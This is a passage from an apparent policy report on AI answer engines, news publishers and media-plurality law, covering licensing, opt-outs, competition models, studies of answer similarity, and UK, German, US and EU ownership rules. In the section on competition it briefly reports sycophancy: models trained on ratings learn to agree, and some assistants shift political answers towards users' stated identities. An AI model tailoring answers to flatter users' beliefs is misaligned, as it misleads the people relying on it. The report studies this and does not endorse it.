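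Google could reply that search users now expect direct answers, and that a modern search engine needs recent articles to provide them. If the Commission accepted that AI answers are part of search, the disputed condition would look more closely related to the service publishers receive. Google could also point to the opt-out, which makes it harder to prove that publishers are still compelled to accept the condition, though it does not settle whether the earlier terms were fair.

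Compensation may be the most difficult point. The Commission could compare Google's price of zero with the fees other AI companies pay for licences, but Google also sends publishers visitors, which those companies mostly do not. The Commission would have to subtract the value of those visits and estimate how much one newspaper contributed to answers that combine several sources. It could avoid setting a price by requiring an effective opt-out and leaving publishers to negotiate.

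Procedure also makes a large difference. The American publishers had to present a complete legal theory before they could demand Google's internal documents, whereas the Commission can require companies to provide information while it is still deciding what to allege. The Commission does not have to show that it suffered a loss, and a trade association can give it evidence without running the case. But the Commission controls the pace, and a decision against Google would not by itself award publishers damages.

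### What payment and withdrawal do to plurality

If Google paid for the reporting it uses, some newspapers could keep journalists they would otherwise lay off. That matters for plurality because an answer engine can't cite a report of a council meeting if no journalist covered it. But the benefit depends on which publishers get the money and whether they spend it on reporting. A competition authority that secures fair terms would not normally control either.

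PYMNTS mentions a pilot in which Google pays roughly 100 publishers for contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. AI systems cite thousands of news sites, so even though one publisher may own dozens of them, paying 100 publishers would probably leave out most of the local press.

Private licensing tends to favour large publishers, because negotiating a contract costs about the same whether it covers one site or thirty. A developer that signs with Penske gets more than 25 publications, while one that signs with Helena World Chronicle gets two local sites. If the developer then favours licensed articles, large publishers gain both money and prominence. None of the American rulings tested whether licences affect citations in this way, and a licensed newspaper may be cited often simply because it covers more subjects.

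How much each outlet receives also depends on the payment formula. If an answer engine shared €10 million among the four outlets in the earlier example, paying by citation would give outlet A €6 million and outlet D €500,000, while paying by readers' visits would give A €4 million and D €1 million. Paying by citation seems fairer as a price for use, but it gives the most to outlets that the engine already favours. Paying for each journalist employed would support reporting more directly, but someone would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

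Payments can also make newspapers dependent on the company that selects them. A publisher that gets a tenth of its income from Google may hesitate to opt out, complain to a regulator or investigate Google. A fund run by an independent body would reduce that risk, as would payments from several AI companies.

Withdrawal more directly affects what readers see. In the same four-outlet country, outlet B receives 25% of the citations and the concentration index is 4,350. If B opts out and the engine divides its citations among the others in the same proportions, A's share rises from 60% to 80% and the index to about 6,600. If A, the largest outlet, leaves instead, the index still rises, to about 4,700, because only three outlets remain.

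The publishers most able to opt out of AI answers are probably those with loyal subscribers and many direct visitors. Some of these publishers do expensive original reporting. Sites that depend on advertising may have to stay, and anyone who publishes machine-written pages to influence answers has a strong reason to stay. An opt-out could therefore protect good newspapers but make the sources of AI answers worse.

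A publisher decides whether to let Google use its articles in AI answers based on its own income, and it has no duty to consider how its absence changes an answer. When a newspaper opts out, an answer about a local scandal that it uncovered may rely on the council's press release instead, with no sign that a better source exists. This is not a good reason to deny publishers the choice. If they had to supply their articles on whatever terms Google offered, some might eventually stop producing them, and readers would lose the reporting everywhere.

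## Whether more competing assistants would mean more viewpoints

If the remedies on default contracts, search data and phones work, people will have more assistants to choose from, but they may not come across more viewpoints. Economists have studied the same problem in radio, television and newspapers since the 1950s, and have described markets in which a monopolist offers more variety than two competitors do.

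People expect three benefits from competition among assistants. The first is protection against control by one owner, so that no single company decides what the public reads about the Paramount merger, for example. The second is variety of sources, which means that answers draw on many independent reporters and experts. The third is variety of viewpoints, which means that readers encounter both the critics' case and the companies' reply. One benefit does not guarantee the others. Ten separately owned assistants could all rely on one news agency's report, and a single assistant could cite forty newspapers that all support the merger. Wildman and Owen's *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry* makes a related distinction for television between access diversity, which depends on the number of independent gatekeepers, and content diversity, the range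 of programmes on offer.

### Steiner's model of programme choice

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner modelled how radio stations choose what to broadcast. If 5,000 people want programme type A and 2,000 want type B, two competing stations will both offer A, because each gets 2,500 listeners and would get only 2,000 by switching to B. A monopolist with two stations would gain nothing by offering A twice, so it offers both types and reaches all 7,000 people.

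A third competitor changes the result. It would get only about 1,667 listeners if all three stations offered A, so it does better by choosing B. In a market with two types, somebody serves the minority once the number of competitors exceeds the ratio of the majority to the minority, which here is 2.5. If only 400 people wanted B, it would take 13 stations. Anderson, Kind and Schjelderup (2006), in *Broadcasting, advertising finance and the rationale for public broadcasting*, give an example in which 70% of listeners want rock music, 20% want country and 10% want opera. Country appears with the fourth station, but opera is certain only with the tenth.

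The same arithmetic can apply to political news. In *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves*, Spitzer imagines a town where 700 viewers prefer moderate news, 150 liberal and 150 conservative. Three separately owned stations all broadcast moderate news and get about 233 viewers each. If two merge, their owner gets about 467 viewers by keeping both stations moderate, but 500 by making one liberal or conservative. Spitzer concluded that regulators should presume such mergers lawful in small markets. The paper grew out of consulting work for the National Association of Broadcasters, which would benefit from that rule, though Spitzer says the association neither paid for the paper nor had a say in it.

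These results depend on strong assumptions. Brenner's *Government Regulation of Radio Program Format Changes* lists several that Steiner made, including that programmes fall into identifiable types, that listening is free and that each station wants as many listeners as possible. Steiner also assumed that each person follows one programme at a time and switches off if no station offers their favourite type, and that every listener brings in the same revenue.

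If people will accept a second choice, a monopolist may offer less variety than competing firms would. Wildman and Owen explain that when everyone would watch some less appealing programme rather than nothing, a monopolist saves money by offering only that programme. For an assistant, the equivalent might be a cautious answer that users accept even though it fully satisfies none of them.

A large group can also go unserved if its members bring in less revenue. In another example from Anderson and colleagues, 51% of viewers are in their twenties and 49% are elderly, but advertisers pay three times as much to reach a younger viewer. Three commercial channels would all serve the young. Subscriptions reduce this problem because a small group that cares strongly about a programme can pay enough to keep it going. An assistant provider that relies on advertising therefore has more reason to neglect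 minority tastes than one that relies on subscriptions.

Even programme types have been hard to classify in practice. In the 1970s an American appeals court told the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio stations, to consider whether the public would lose a unique format when a Chicago classical station planned to switch to rock. The Commission preferred to leave formats to the market. Brenner recounts that the court and the Commission could not agree on whether Chicago had another adequate classical station. A regulator that tried to count viewpoints would face a much harder version of this dispute.

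### What changes when each user gets a separate answer

A radio station broadcasts one programme at a time, but an assistant writes a new answer for each user. In Steiner's terms, it has a channel for every listener. It can give A to the 5,000 and B to the 2,000 at little extra cost. Two competitors therefore no longer have a reason to neglect the minority, and a monopoly no longer has an advantage over competition.

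Personalisation may also mean that each person sees only the kind of answer the system predicts they will like. The population as a whole would get varied answers, but an individual might get less variety than a radio listener who changes stations.

Some assistants already adapt their political answers in this way. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems. The users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved as follows:

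| System | Whom it gave a position | Whether the position moved towards the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Most users | Yes, for liberals and conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% of strongly conservative users, almost nobody else | No |
| Grok 4.3 | A minority of users | Yes, but only for conservatives |
| Gemma 4, Google's downloadable model | Almost nobody | No |

GPT-5.5 may give a liberal and a conservative different viewpoints, but only one each. If a new rival adapted its answers to users' beliefs in the same way, neither user would see anything different by switching to it. But on climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave firm answers whatever the user believed. Timoneda tested the commercial models through their programming interfaces (APIs), so the consumer apps may behave differently.

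### How rivals make suppression harder

The best argument for more competitors concerns attempts to hide something. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, present a simplified version of a model by the economists Besley and Prat. Several news firms have the same story, which would damage the government, and the government offers each of them a bribe to keep quiet. A firm that broke the silence alone would earn all the revenue from the story, R, so it will not accept less than R. If there are N firms and silence is worth V to the government, suppression is possible only if

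N × R ≤ V

Suppose suppressing a story is worth €10 million to the government, and publishing it would earn a firm €3 million. Bribing three firms would be worthwhile for the government at €9 million, but bribing four would cost €12 million, more than the silence is worth.

The case of the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, was similar. In 1971 the US government obtained a court order that stopped the New York Times from publishing them. The source then offered them to three television networks, which refused, and to the Washington Post, which accepted. Because the Times could not publish, the Post had an exclusive story. In 2004 CBS delayed broadcasting its pictures of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq at the request of the most senior US military officer. It broadcast them after learning that the New Yorker was about to publish some.

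Threats may work better than bribes for a government trying to influence many firms. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that a government can deter any number of firms by threatening a severe enough punishment, because it never has to carry the punishment out. A regulator with power over every assistant could use threats in the same way.

The model also assumes that once one firm publishes a story, everyone learns it. That fits newspapers better than assistants, which answer each user in private. If nine assistants leave out a bribery allegation and the tenth mentions it, users of the nine may never hear about it. But journalists and auditors could still investigate the difference between the answers. With only one assistant, they would have to notice the omission without another assistant's answer to compare.

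Competitors can also correct a slant that comes from the owner's politics. In the nineteenth century, Democratic newspapers gave prominent coverage to the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which congressmen, most of them Republicans, took bribes. Several Republican papers first called the story a lie, but they eventually reported as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the Republican editors feared for their credibility once readers learned the truth elsewhere. This pressure works only if owners value a reputation for accuracy and at least some readers hear from more than one source.

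### When competition rewards agreement

Competition pushes firms to supply what customers want, and customers sometimes want their beliefs confirmed. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, analyse a market in which readers have this preference and newspapers can slant stories to please them. Where readers share a belief, competing newspapers all slant towards it, and competition lowers the price but does not reduce the slant. Where readers disagree, the newspapers divide the audience and take more extreme positions, though a person who read all of them could still get an unbiased picture.

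Competition among American newspapers in the early twentieth century produced different viewpoints, though often for different readers. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, found that households preferred newspapers that shared their politics, and that newspapers used their political orientation to distinguish themselves from competitors.

How harmful this is depends on why people choose sources they agree with. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that some readers sincerely believe such sources are more accurate. Those readers may leave if a competitor exposes an error, so competition gives the source a reason to be accurate. Others enjoy having their views confirmed and will stay even if they know the source leaves things out.

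The incentive to please may be stronger for assistants than for newspapers. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree. A newspaper also has to choose one slant for all its readers, whereas an assistant can agree with people on both sides of an issue. The remedy in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model is to read several sources, but many users will not make the effort. Few people who get news from chatbots click through to the original source, and comparing several assistants takes more work.

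### How alike different models' answers are

New competitors add little variety if their models give much the same answers as the existing ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree on multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on correct answers. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would probably agree more often than random guessers.

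*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate the models' similarity. An unexpected event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the errors of any two forecasters would show some correlation.

Questions without a correct answer are more relevant to viewpoints. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They then compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical. Two models from different companies began a description of phone cases with the same words, "Elevate your iPhone with our".

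Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to one question resemble each other simply because they share a subject. When they compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared subject explains only part of the resemblance. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Neither study collected answers from people for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite other research on creative tasks that did, which found that language models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

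Researchers disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.32.

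Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of homogeneity instead of one in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Across five families of models, the distance between whole answers fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but rose by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence. The sentence measure also agreed better with human judgments of meaning, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.42. Models may thus be covering the same general topics while differing more in the details. In an answer about a merger, those details could include which objections the model mentions.

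The models' default answers on politics share some tendencies. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that, for every model except Grok, liberals on average approved of the answers more than conservatives did, though the lean varied by issue. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election. When the request was neutral, no model opposed any proposition in a majority of its responses, though the propositions' wording may partly explain this. The models differed in how often they took a side, and GPT's responses were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the propositions.

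Grok resembles the third station in Steiner's model. According to Timoneda, xAI's leadership presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke", so a new competitor chose an audience that the others served less well. But the viewpoint Grok added depends on one company. Timoneda found that Grok 3 moved towards liberal users on abortion and that the later Grok 4.3 did not.

### Why the answers are alike

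Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web pages. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as a shared source, and adds that developers use similar model designs and training objectives. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some models have learned from text that other models generated.

The later stages of training can also make models' answers more similar. Qiu and colleagues followed two models whose developers had published versions from each stage. The distance between the models' answers fell from 0.252 to 0.172 when the developers trained them on preferences between answers. Similarity may also be a side effect of quality, since Kim and colleagues found more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

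A shared search index could also make answers about current events more alike. Two assistants that buy results from Bing start with much the same pages, whatever their models learned in training. This could explain why different systems cite the same news outlets, but the studies of similarity did not test it. Researchers could test it by connecting one model to two indexes, then two models to one index, and seeing which change affects the answers more.

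### What additional rivals would supply

More competing assistants would most reliably protect against one owner's control. If a company orders its assistant to leave out a story, people can still get the story from another. Wildman and Owen thought American merger policy already protected access diversity in television well enough, because it began to scrutinise mergers at a concentration index of 1,000. For assistants, the index also has to be calculated for the companies that develop the underlying models. Ten assistants of equal size have an index of 1,000, but if five run on one developer's model and five on another's, the index for developers is 5,000, and either developer could change the answers of five assistants at once.

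More rivals would probably add some variety of sources, but not in proportion to their number. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had decided independently. Twenty assistants choosing among newspapers could similarly all pass over the same small titles. Separate indexes and different licensing deals with publishers would make their sources differ more than shared search data would, but might also narrow each assistant's selection.

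Variety of viewpoints is the least certain benefit of more competition. Competing assistants may all give the same cautious answer, or each may give its users answers that match what they already believe. A rival with a distinct political outlook adds a viewpoint to the market, but mainly reaches the people who choose it. Someone who uses only one assistant gets more variety from an answer that includes both the critics' case against the Paramount merger and the companies' reply than from a choice among five assistants that each take a side.

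## Media ownership limits and plurality reviews of mergers

The German publisher Axel Springer completed its purchase of the Telegraph on 30 June 2026, after three years in which the British newspaper had no settled owner (Tobitt, 2026, *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*). Since December 2023, Axel Springer has also had an agreement that lets OpenAI use its journalism in ChatGPT's answers. In Britain, a minister can review the sale of a newspaper because the buyer gains control of it. A licensing agreement like OpenAI's gives no such control, so it doesn't need this review, even though ChatGPT has far more users than the Telegraph has readers.

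Like competition among assistants, ownership law guards against control by one owner, but lawmakers wrote its rules for newspapers and broadcasters.

### The British public-interest test

The UK has one fixed limit on owning both newspapers and television. A group with 20% or more of the national newspaper market may not hold more than 20% of a company that runs Channel 3, the network best known as ITV. The Enterprise Act 2002 provides a flexible test for other media mergers, as the UK government's *Consultation on updating the media mergers regime* explains.

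The culture secretary can intervene if a merger is large enough and may affect one of the public interests listed in the Act. For news, these are accurate presentation, free expression of opinion, a sufficient plurality of views, and a sufficient plurality of people who control the media serving each audience. A merger is normally large enough if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, or £70 million in media cases, or if the merged companies supply at least 25% of a product or service. Since 2025, a merger has also qualified if one company has a 33% share of supply and a UK turnover above £350 million. Google, with more than 90% of UK searches, could therefore face a review even if it bought a small local newspaper.

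The minister starts the process with a public interest intervention notice. The CMA then reports on competition, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, reports on the public interest. The minister can then accept commitments from the companies or order a longer CMA investigation, and makes the final decision on the public interest. If a foreign state would gain control or influence over a newspaper business with a turnover of at least £2 million, the minister must block or undo the deal.

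The test is in regular use. In February 2026, the minister issued a notice about the Daily Mail owner's bid for the Telegraph, according to the CMA's *Daily Mail and General Trust plc / Telegraph Media Group merger inquiry* (2026). The minister issued another on 4 November about the broadcaster Sky's plan to buy ITV's television business. The CMA's *Sky / ITV merger inquiry* (2026) gives 27 January 2027 as the deadline for both reports.

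Until recently, "newspaper" in the Act meant a daily, Sunday or local paper. Ofcom recommended in 2021 that the test cover all "news creators", including online-only outlets and news agencies, and its *Review of the Media Ownership Rules 2024* (2024) repeated the advice. The government chose a narrower change because it feared burdening too many companies. Parliament finished considering the changes in July 2025, and ministers made the *Enterprise Act 2002 (Definition of Newspaper) Order 2025* (2025) that month.

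The definition in the government's consultation covers online and printed publications that appear or update periodically and include news under editorial control. A publisher has editorial control if it is responsible for the content, how it is presented and the original decision to publish it. The government said Google News and Apple News would not qualify because they neither commission the news they carry nor make the original decision to publish it.

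An answer engine probably falls outside this definition too, although less clearly than an aggregator does. Unlike an aggregator, its developer produces the wording of the answer. The Munich court also viewed an AI Overview as a self-contained statement, which supports the argument that the developer is responsible for the content. But the developer does not commission the underlying reporting, and an answer written for one person on request is hard to describe as a periodical. The government also said it wanted to exclude intermediaries.

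### How Ofcom assessed Fox and Sky

In December 2016 the American media company 21st Century Fox announced a bid for the 61% of Sky that it did not own. Fox had links to News Corp, the owner of The Sun and The Times, through the Murdoch Family Trust. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by 21st Century Fox, Inc of Sky Plc* records that the trust held about 39% of the votes in each company. Ofcom considered this enough for material influence, so it assessed Fox, Sky and News Corp together.

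Ofcom's *Public interest test for the proposed acquisition of Sky plc* (2017) found that the deal would barely change the number of news providers. News consumption gave more cause for concern. The combined group would reach 31% of adults who followed the news, compared with 77% for the BBC, 39% for ITN (which makes news programmes for ITV and other channels) and 17% for the owner of the Daily Mail. It would account for 10% of news consumption, about the same as ITN and far behind the BBC's 42%.

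These figures alone would not have made a strong case against the deal, but Ofcom also considered how influential each source was. Viewers trusted Sky News about as much as the BBC, while only about a third of The Sun's readers considered it trustworthy. ITN had to adapt its style and editorial approach to the channels that bought its programmes, so Ofcom thought that, with a similar share, the Murdoch group might have a stronger voice than ITN.

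Newspapers could also influence people who never read them. Ofcom cited a Cardiff University study of the 2015 election, which found that over 60% of election items in television bulletins had already appeared in a newspaper. About 23% of those items originated in News Corp newspapers, more than in any other group's titles. The study did not prove that broadcasters copied the newspapers, since both were covering the same campaign.

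Evidence of political influence was harder to weigh. Politicians had told an earlier inquiry, led by the judge Brian Leveson, that Rupert Murdoch had immense power, and critics of the deal counted News Corp's meetings with ministers. Ofcom accepted that meetings were only a rough indication of influence, but concluded that the deal might increase the Murdoch family's political influence. Impartiality rules for broadcasters did not remove this concern, because an owner could still affect which stories Sky News covered and which commentators it invited.

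Fox offered to set up an independent editorial board for Sky News, which Ofcom thought would reduce the risk. The minister still sent the case to the CMA, which concluded in 2018 that the deal would be against the public interest. Fox then proposed selling Sky News to Disney, but the American company Comcast outbid Fox for the whole of Sky.

Much of this reasoning would apply to an answer engine, which can also choose stories, gain users' trust and influence people indirectly, for example when journalists use it for research. In its report on an earlier bid for the Telegraph, by the Abu Dhabi-backed investor RedBird IMI, Ofcom organised its analysis around whether the buyer would have the incentive and the ability to influence the newspaper. Ofcom could ask the same two questions about an AI company without measuring its audience precisely, but in a merger review it asks them only after a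 minister has issued a notice.

### Who gets credit for an AI answer

For consumption across different media, Ofcom uses a measure called the share of references, which it explains in its *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015). Researchers ask people which news sources they use and how often. They weight each reference by frequency and divide:

share of a source = its weighted references ÷ weighted references to all sources

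Suppose the survey covers one reader, who in a month watches BBC News 20 times, visits newspaper A's website 10 times and asks an assistant about the news 10 times. Newspaper A is the only source for the assistant's answers. The table compares three ways of counting these habits.

| Who gets credit for the answers | BBC | Newspaper A | Assistant | Total references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant only | 20 (50%) | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) | 40 |
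| Newspaper only | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 40 |
| Both | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 50 |

If both get credit, the BBC loses ten percentage points even though the reader watches as much BBC News as before. The Media Reform Coalition, which campaigns against concentrated media ownership, raised this objection in *Ofcom's Plurality Framework* (2015) when Ofcom decided to include search engines and social networks in its measures. The coalition warned that counting intermediaries could count the same news twice.

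The choice of which to credit could decide a merger review. If the assistant's developer bought newspaper A, the newspaper owner's measured share of this reader's news would rise from 25% to 50% if only the assistant were credited, and from 40% to 60% if both were. If only the newspaper were credited, the share would stay at 50%.

Ofcom avoids some of the problem by measuring intermediaries separately from news sources. That works reasonably well when a search result leads to a newspaper's website, since the reader can report both the search engine and the newspaper. Someone who reads a composed answer may remember asking ChatGPT but not which outlets it cited, especially as few users follow the links, so a survey would tend to miss the newspapers' contribution. Regulators could get better data from the company's citation records, but they would still have to decide how to divide the credit.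 If ten answers each cited three newspapers and each citation counted in full, they would produce 30 references.

Radio offers a precedent. In 2017 Sky supplied news to most British commercial stations through an agency. The two largest radio groups, Bauer and Global, said they also used other sources and had substantial editorial control, and Ofcom checked this by sampling their output. It treated the two groups' news as their own and attributed news to Sky only on smaller stations that relied on its material. Critics replied that the stations' headlines were often alike, which suggested that Sky still influenced them.

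By the same reasoning, an assistant that selects and rewrites several newspapers' reports would be credited with its answers, while one that repeats a single agency's bulletin would not. The radio precedent therefore suggests that most answer engines belong in the first row of the table. That row accounts for the developer's power to choose and phrase the news, but not for the newspaper's power to decide what to investigate.

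Ofcom uses several measures. It also asks how important, impartial and trustworthy people find each source, and considers how companies govern their newsrooms. It removed the HHI from its framework in 2015 because it preferred to look directly at each provider's share.

### What Germany's television limit records

Germany relies more heavily on a numerical threshold. Its Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the federal states, allows a company to run any number of national television channels unless it gains dominant power over public opinion. The treaty presumes such power when the company's channels average 30% of all viewing over a year.

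The presumption also applies from 25% if the company dominates a related media market, such as newspapers or radio, or if its television and related activities together give it as much influence as a 30% television share would. When regulators apply the 25% threshold, they deduct up to five points if the broadcaster carries regional programmes and gives airtime to independent producers.

A company over the limit cannot start or buy more channels. It must also sell holdings, reduce its position in related markets or accept measures that increase variety, such as giving airtime to outsiders. These rules apply even if the company reached 30% by attracting viewers rather than buying a competitor. In this respect German law goes further than the British test, but only for television.

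An assistant's television audience share is zero, however many people get news from it. Leaving assistants out of the measure can push a broadcaster over the limit even when its audience has not grown. Suppose Germans watch 100 million hours of television a week, and one broadcaster accounts for 28 million of them, or 28%. Viewers of other channels then replace 20 million hours of television with an assistant. Those hours are no longer counted, so the total falls to 80 million and the broadcaster's unchanged 28 million hours become 35%, which is above the limit.

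Counting related markets is only a partial solution. If regulators accepted that assistants are a related market, a broadcaster with 26% of viewing that also owned the leading assistant might exceed the limit. This approach would not work for OpenAI, because it has no television channel to which regulators could add ChatGPT's influence.

Germany's commission on media concentration (KEK) once tried to give related markets much more weight. When Axel Springer wanted to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1 in 2005, the group had about 22% of viewing. The KEK converted the influence of Springer's newspapers, magazines and websites into equivalent television shares and calculated a total of more than 42%. Regulators refused approval in 2006, and Springer gave up the deal. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court held that the refusal had been unlawful, so regulators would have difficulty applying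 the present treaty to an AI company by converting use of its services into a television share.

### American limits on broadcast licences

American ownership limits apply to companies that hold broadcast licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The best-known limit bars one company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of the country's households, a figure Congress set in 2004. The FCC counts the households a station could reach, whether or not anyone watches, and counts only half of them for stations on the UHF band. A company whose UHF stations reach 60% of households therefore has an official reach of 30%. In June 2025 the FCC reopened the question of changing or abolishing the cap, though some lawyers argue that only Congress can do so.

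Other rules limit how many stations a company can own in one local market, generally two for television. The FCC used to restrict common ownership of two of the four highest-rated stations in a market, but a federal appeals court struck down that restriction in July 2025. Another rule prevents mergers among the four largest networks (ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC).

The FCC's ownership limits no longer cover newspapers. In 2017 the agency abolished its ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same area, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021. Cable channels such as CNN need no broadcast licence, so the limits on stations and networks did not prevent Paramount from putting CNN and CBS News under one owner.

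An AI company that holds no broadcast licence could answer every American's questions about the news and buy any newspaper without breaching an FCC ownership limit. Antitrust law would still apply, but federal law has no general plurality test like the UK's.

### Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires each member state to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect plurality and editorial independence (Article 22). It does not set an ownership limit for the EU. The merger assessment must be separate from the competition review. National authorities must consider the effect on public opinion and the range of media available, safeguards for newsrooms, and whether the companies could survive without the merger. They must also take account of the online environment and the companies'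 other business interests.

If a merger is likely to affect the EU's internal market for media, the national authority must consult the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators. The authority must give the board's opinion serious weight but can depart from it if it explains why.

The Act's definition of a media market concentration includes mergers that involve at least one media service provider or one provider of an online platform that gives access to media content. If OpenAI bought a French newspaper, the deal would meet the definition because the newspaper is a media service provider. A social network's purchase of an assistant could also be covered, because the network is a platform.

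A merger between OpenAI and Perplexity would be harder to include. The term "online platform" comes from the Digital Services Act, where it means a service that stores information and makes it public at its users' request. An answer written for one person does not fit that definition well, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The two companies could argue that neither is a media service provider or an online platform, even though their merger would reduce the number of separately owned answer engines.

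### Growth, licences and mergers between AI companies

The four regimes would treat an AI company differently depending on whether it grew by itself or bought a newspaper.

| Regime | What brings a company under the rules | An assistant gains users without a merger | Its developer buys a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public-interest test | A qualifying merger and a minister's notice | No review | Possible review |
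| German television limit | Television audience share | Counts as zero | Still counts as zero |
| US broadcast limits | Broadcast licences | No limit | No limit |
| Article 22 | A merger with a significant effect on plurality | No review | Possible review under national rules |

Ofcom pointed out in 2010 that a media provider could gain too much influence without a merger, because its audience grew or its competitors closed. The UK government's *Media Plurality Consultation 2013* (2013) noted that Leveson had found no mechanism for dealing with this. Answer engines could make audience growth and closures more likely, since they can attract readers quickly and reduce the visits that keep newspapers in business.

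One consideration in the British test for media mergers is the number of people who control media enterprises. If an AI company that owns no other media enterprise buys a newspaper, one owner replaces another and the number stays the same, so this part of the test may give little reason to object. Ofcom could still examine the effect on free expression and the range of views, as it did for individual newspaper bids.

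A British merger between two AI assistant companies would fall outside all the existing news considerations if neither counted as a media enterprise. But the minister can cite a consideration that is not yet in the Act and then ask Parliament to add it. The Sky/ITV notice does this for the range of on-demand programmes, which the Act does not mention. The minister could do the same for AI answers in the middle of a case, though the companies would have had no warning when they agreed the deal.

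Licences are the hardest arrangement to bring under ownership law. If a newspaper earns 40% of its income from one AI company, and that company's assistant also sends it most of its readers, the company might influence the newspaper more than a shareholder with 10% of the votes could. British law covers material influence as well as outright control, and financial dependence can contribute to material influence. But an ordinary licence gives the AI company no say in how the newspaper is run, so regulators would need evidence of much more than a large payment.

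### Proposals to extend the rules

*The future of news*, a November 2024 report by a UK House of Lords committee, argued that AI companies increasingly act as publishers because they produce news summaries. It also warned that they might gain extensive financial influence over some newspapers, or buy them outright. The committee recommended that the government and Ofcom plan how to bring online news intermediaries within the ownership rules.

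The government had objected that this would burden too many businesses. The committee replied that the rules could be limited to the largest intermediaries, and that a company would face a significant burden only if a minister saw public-interest grounds to investigate. This is a good answer to the concern about small companies, but it is less reassuring for a newspaper in financial trouble, because the prospect of a review can discourage a buyer even if the minister never opens one.

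Ofcom's position has changed. In 2021 it advised leaving intermediaries out for now, partly because the existing test would probably cover their purchases of larger news companies. In a 2022 discussion paper, it called their role in news significant and considered changes to the regulatory framework. Its later paper *The Era of Answer Engines* groups ChatGPT and AI Overviews as generative AI search, but concentrates on search and online safety. In its 2024 ownership review, Ofcom was still asking for its 2021 changes and made no new recommendation on intermediaries.

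The Media Reform Coalition's *Submission to Lords Communications Committee Future of News inquiry* (2024) proposed new criteria to measure how platforms extend the reach of large news companies. A newspaper group can lose print readers and still gain influence if platforms distribute its stories widely. Applying the criteria to answer engines would mean including citations in merger reviews. This is sensible given Carragher's evidence that AI systems' news citations are more concentrated than readers' visits, but it would not help when no newspaper changes hands.

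In 2012, Ofcom proposed plurality reviews every four or five years to cover growth without a merger. It rejected a fixed cap on any company's share of news because a cap could not account for innovation or for whether outlets could survive commercially. The Media Reform Coalition preferred clear limits, which are easier to predict and harder for politicians to manipulate. But the share-of-references example shows how much the result would depend on the counting method, which could put a reader's newspaper under a 30% cap or well over it without any change in what the reader does.

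In Germany, the KEK has long asked the states to replace the focus on television with an assessment of the whole market for opinion, including online intermediaries. Regulators could then count ChatGPT's influence even though OpenAI has no television channel. However, they would need to decide how much weight to give each medium, and the Springer case shows how easily a company can dispute those weights. An hour with an assistant may include only five minutes of news, with the rest spent on a spreadsheet, but those five minutes could affect opinion more than an hour of television in the background.

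Abiri looks at how competition, legal duties to users and a role for local civil society in how the systems operate could make AI companies more trustworthy. Local groups could give people outside the company some influence over an assistant that would be hard to break up. They would need powers of their own, because a company can consult a local panel and ignore its advice.

Breaking up ownership might achieve little. If a regulator forced an AI company to sell a newspaper, the company's assistant could keep citing that newspaper as often as before. If the regulator capped the assistant's audience, the company might have to turn away people who had freely chosen to use it. The German option of giving airtime to independent producers avoids both problems. It could in principle be adapted, for example by reserving part of each news answer for outlets the developer did not select, but someone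 else would then have to select them.

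## Duties on services that select or carry news

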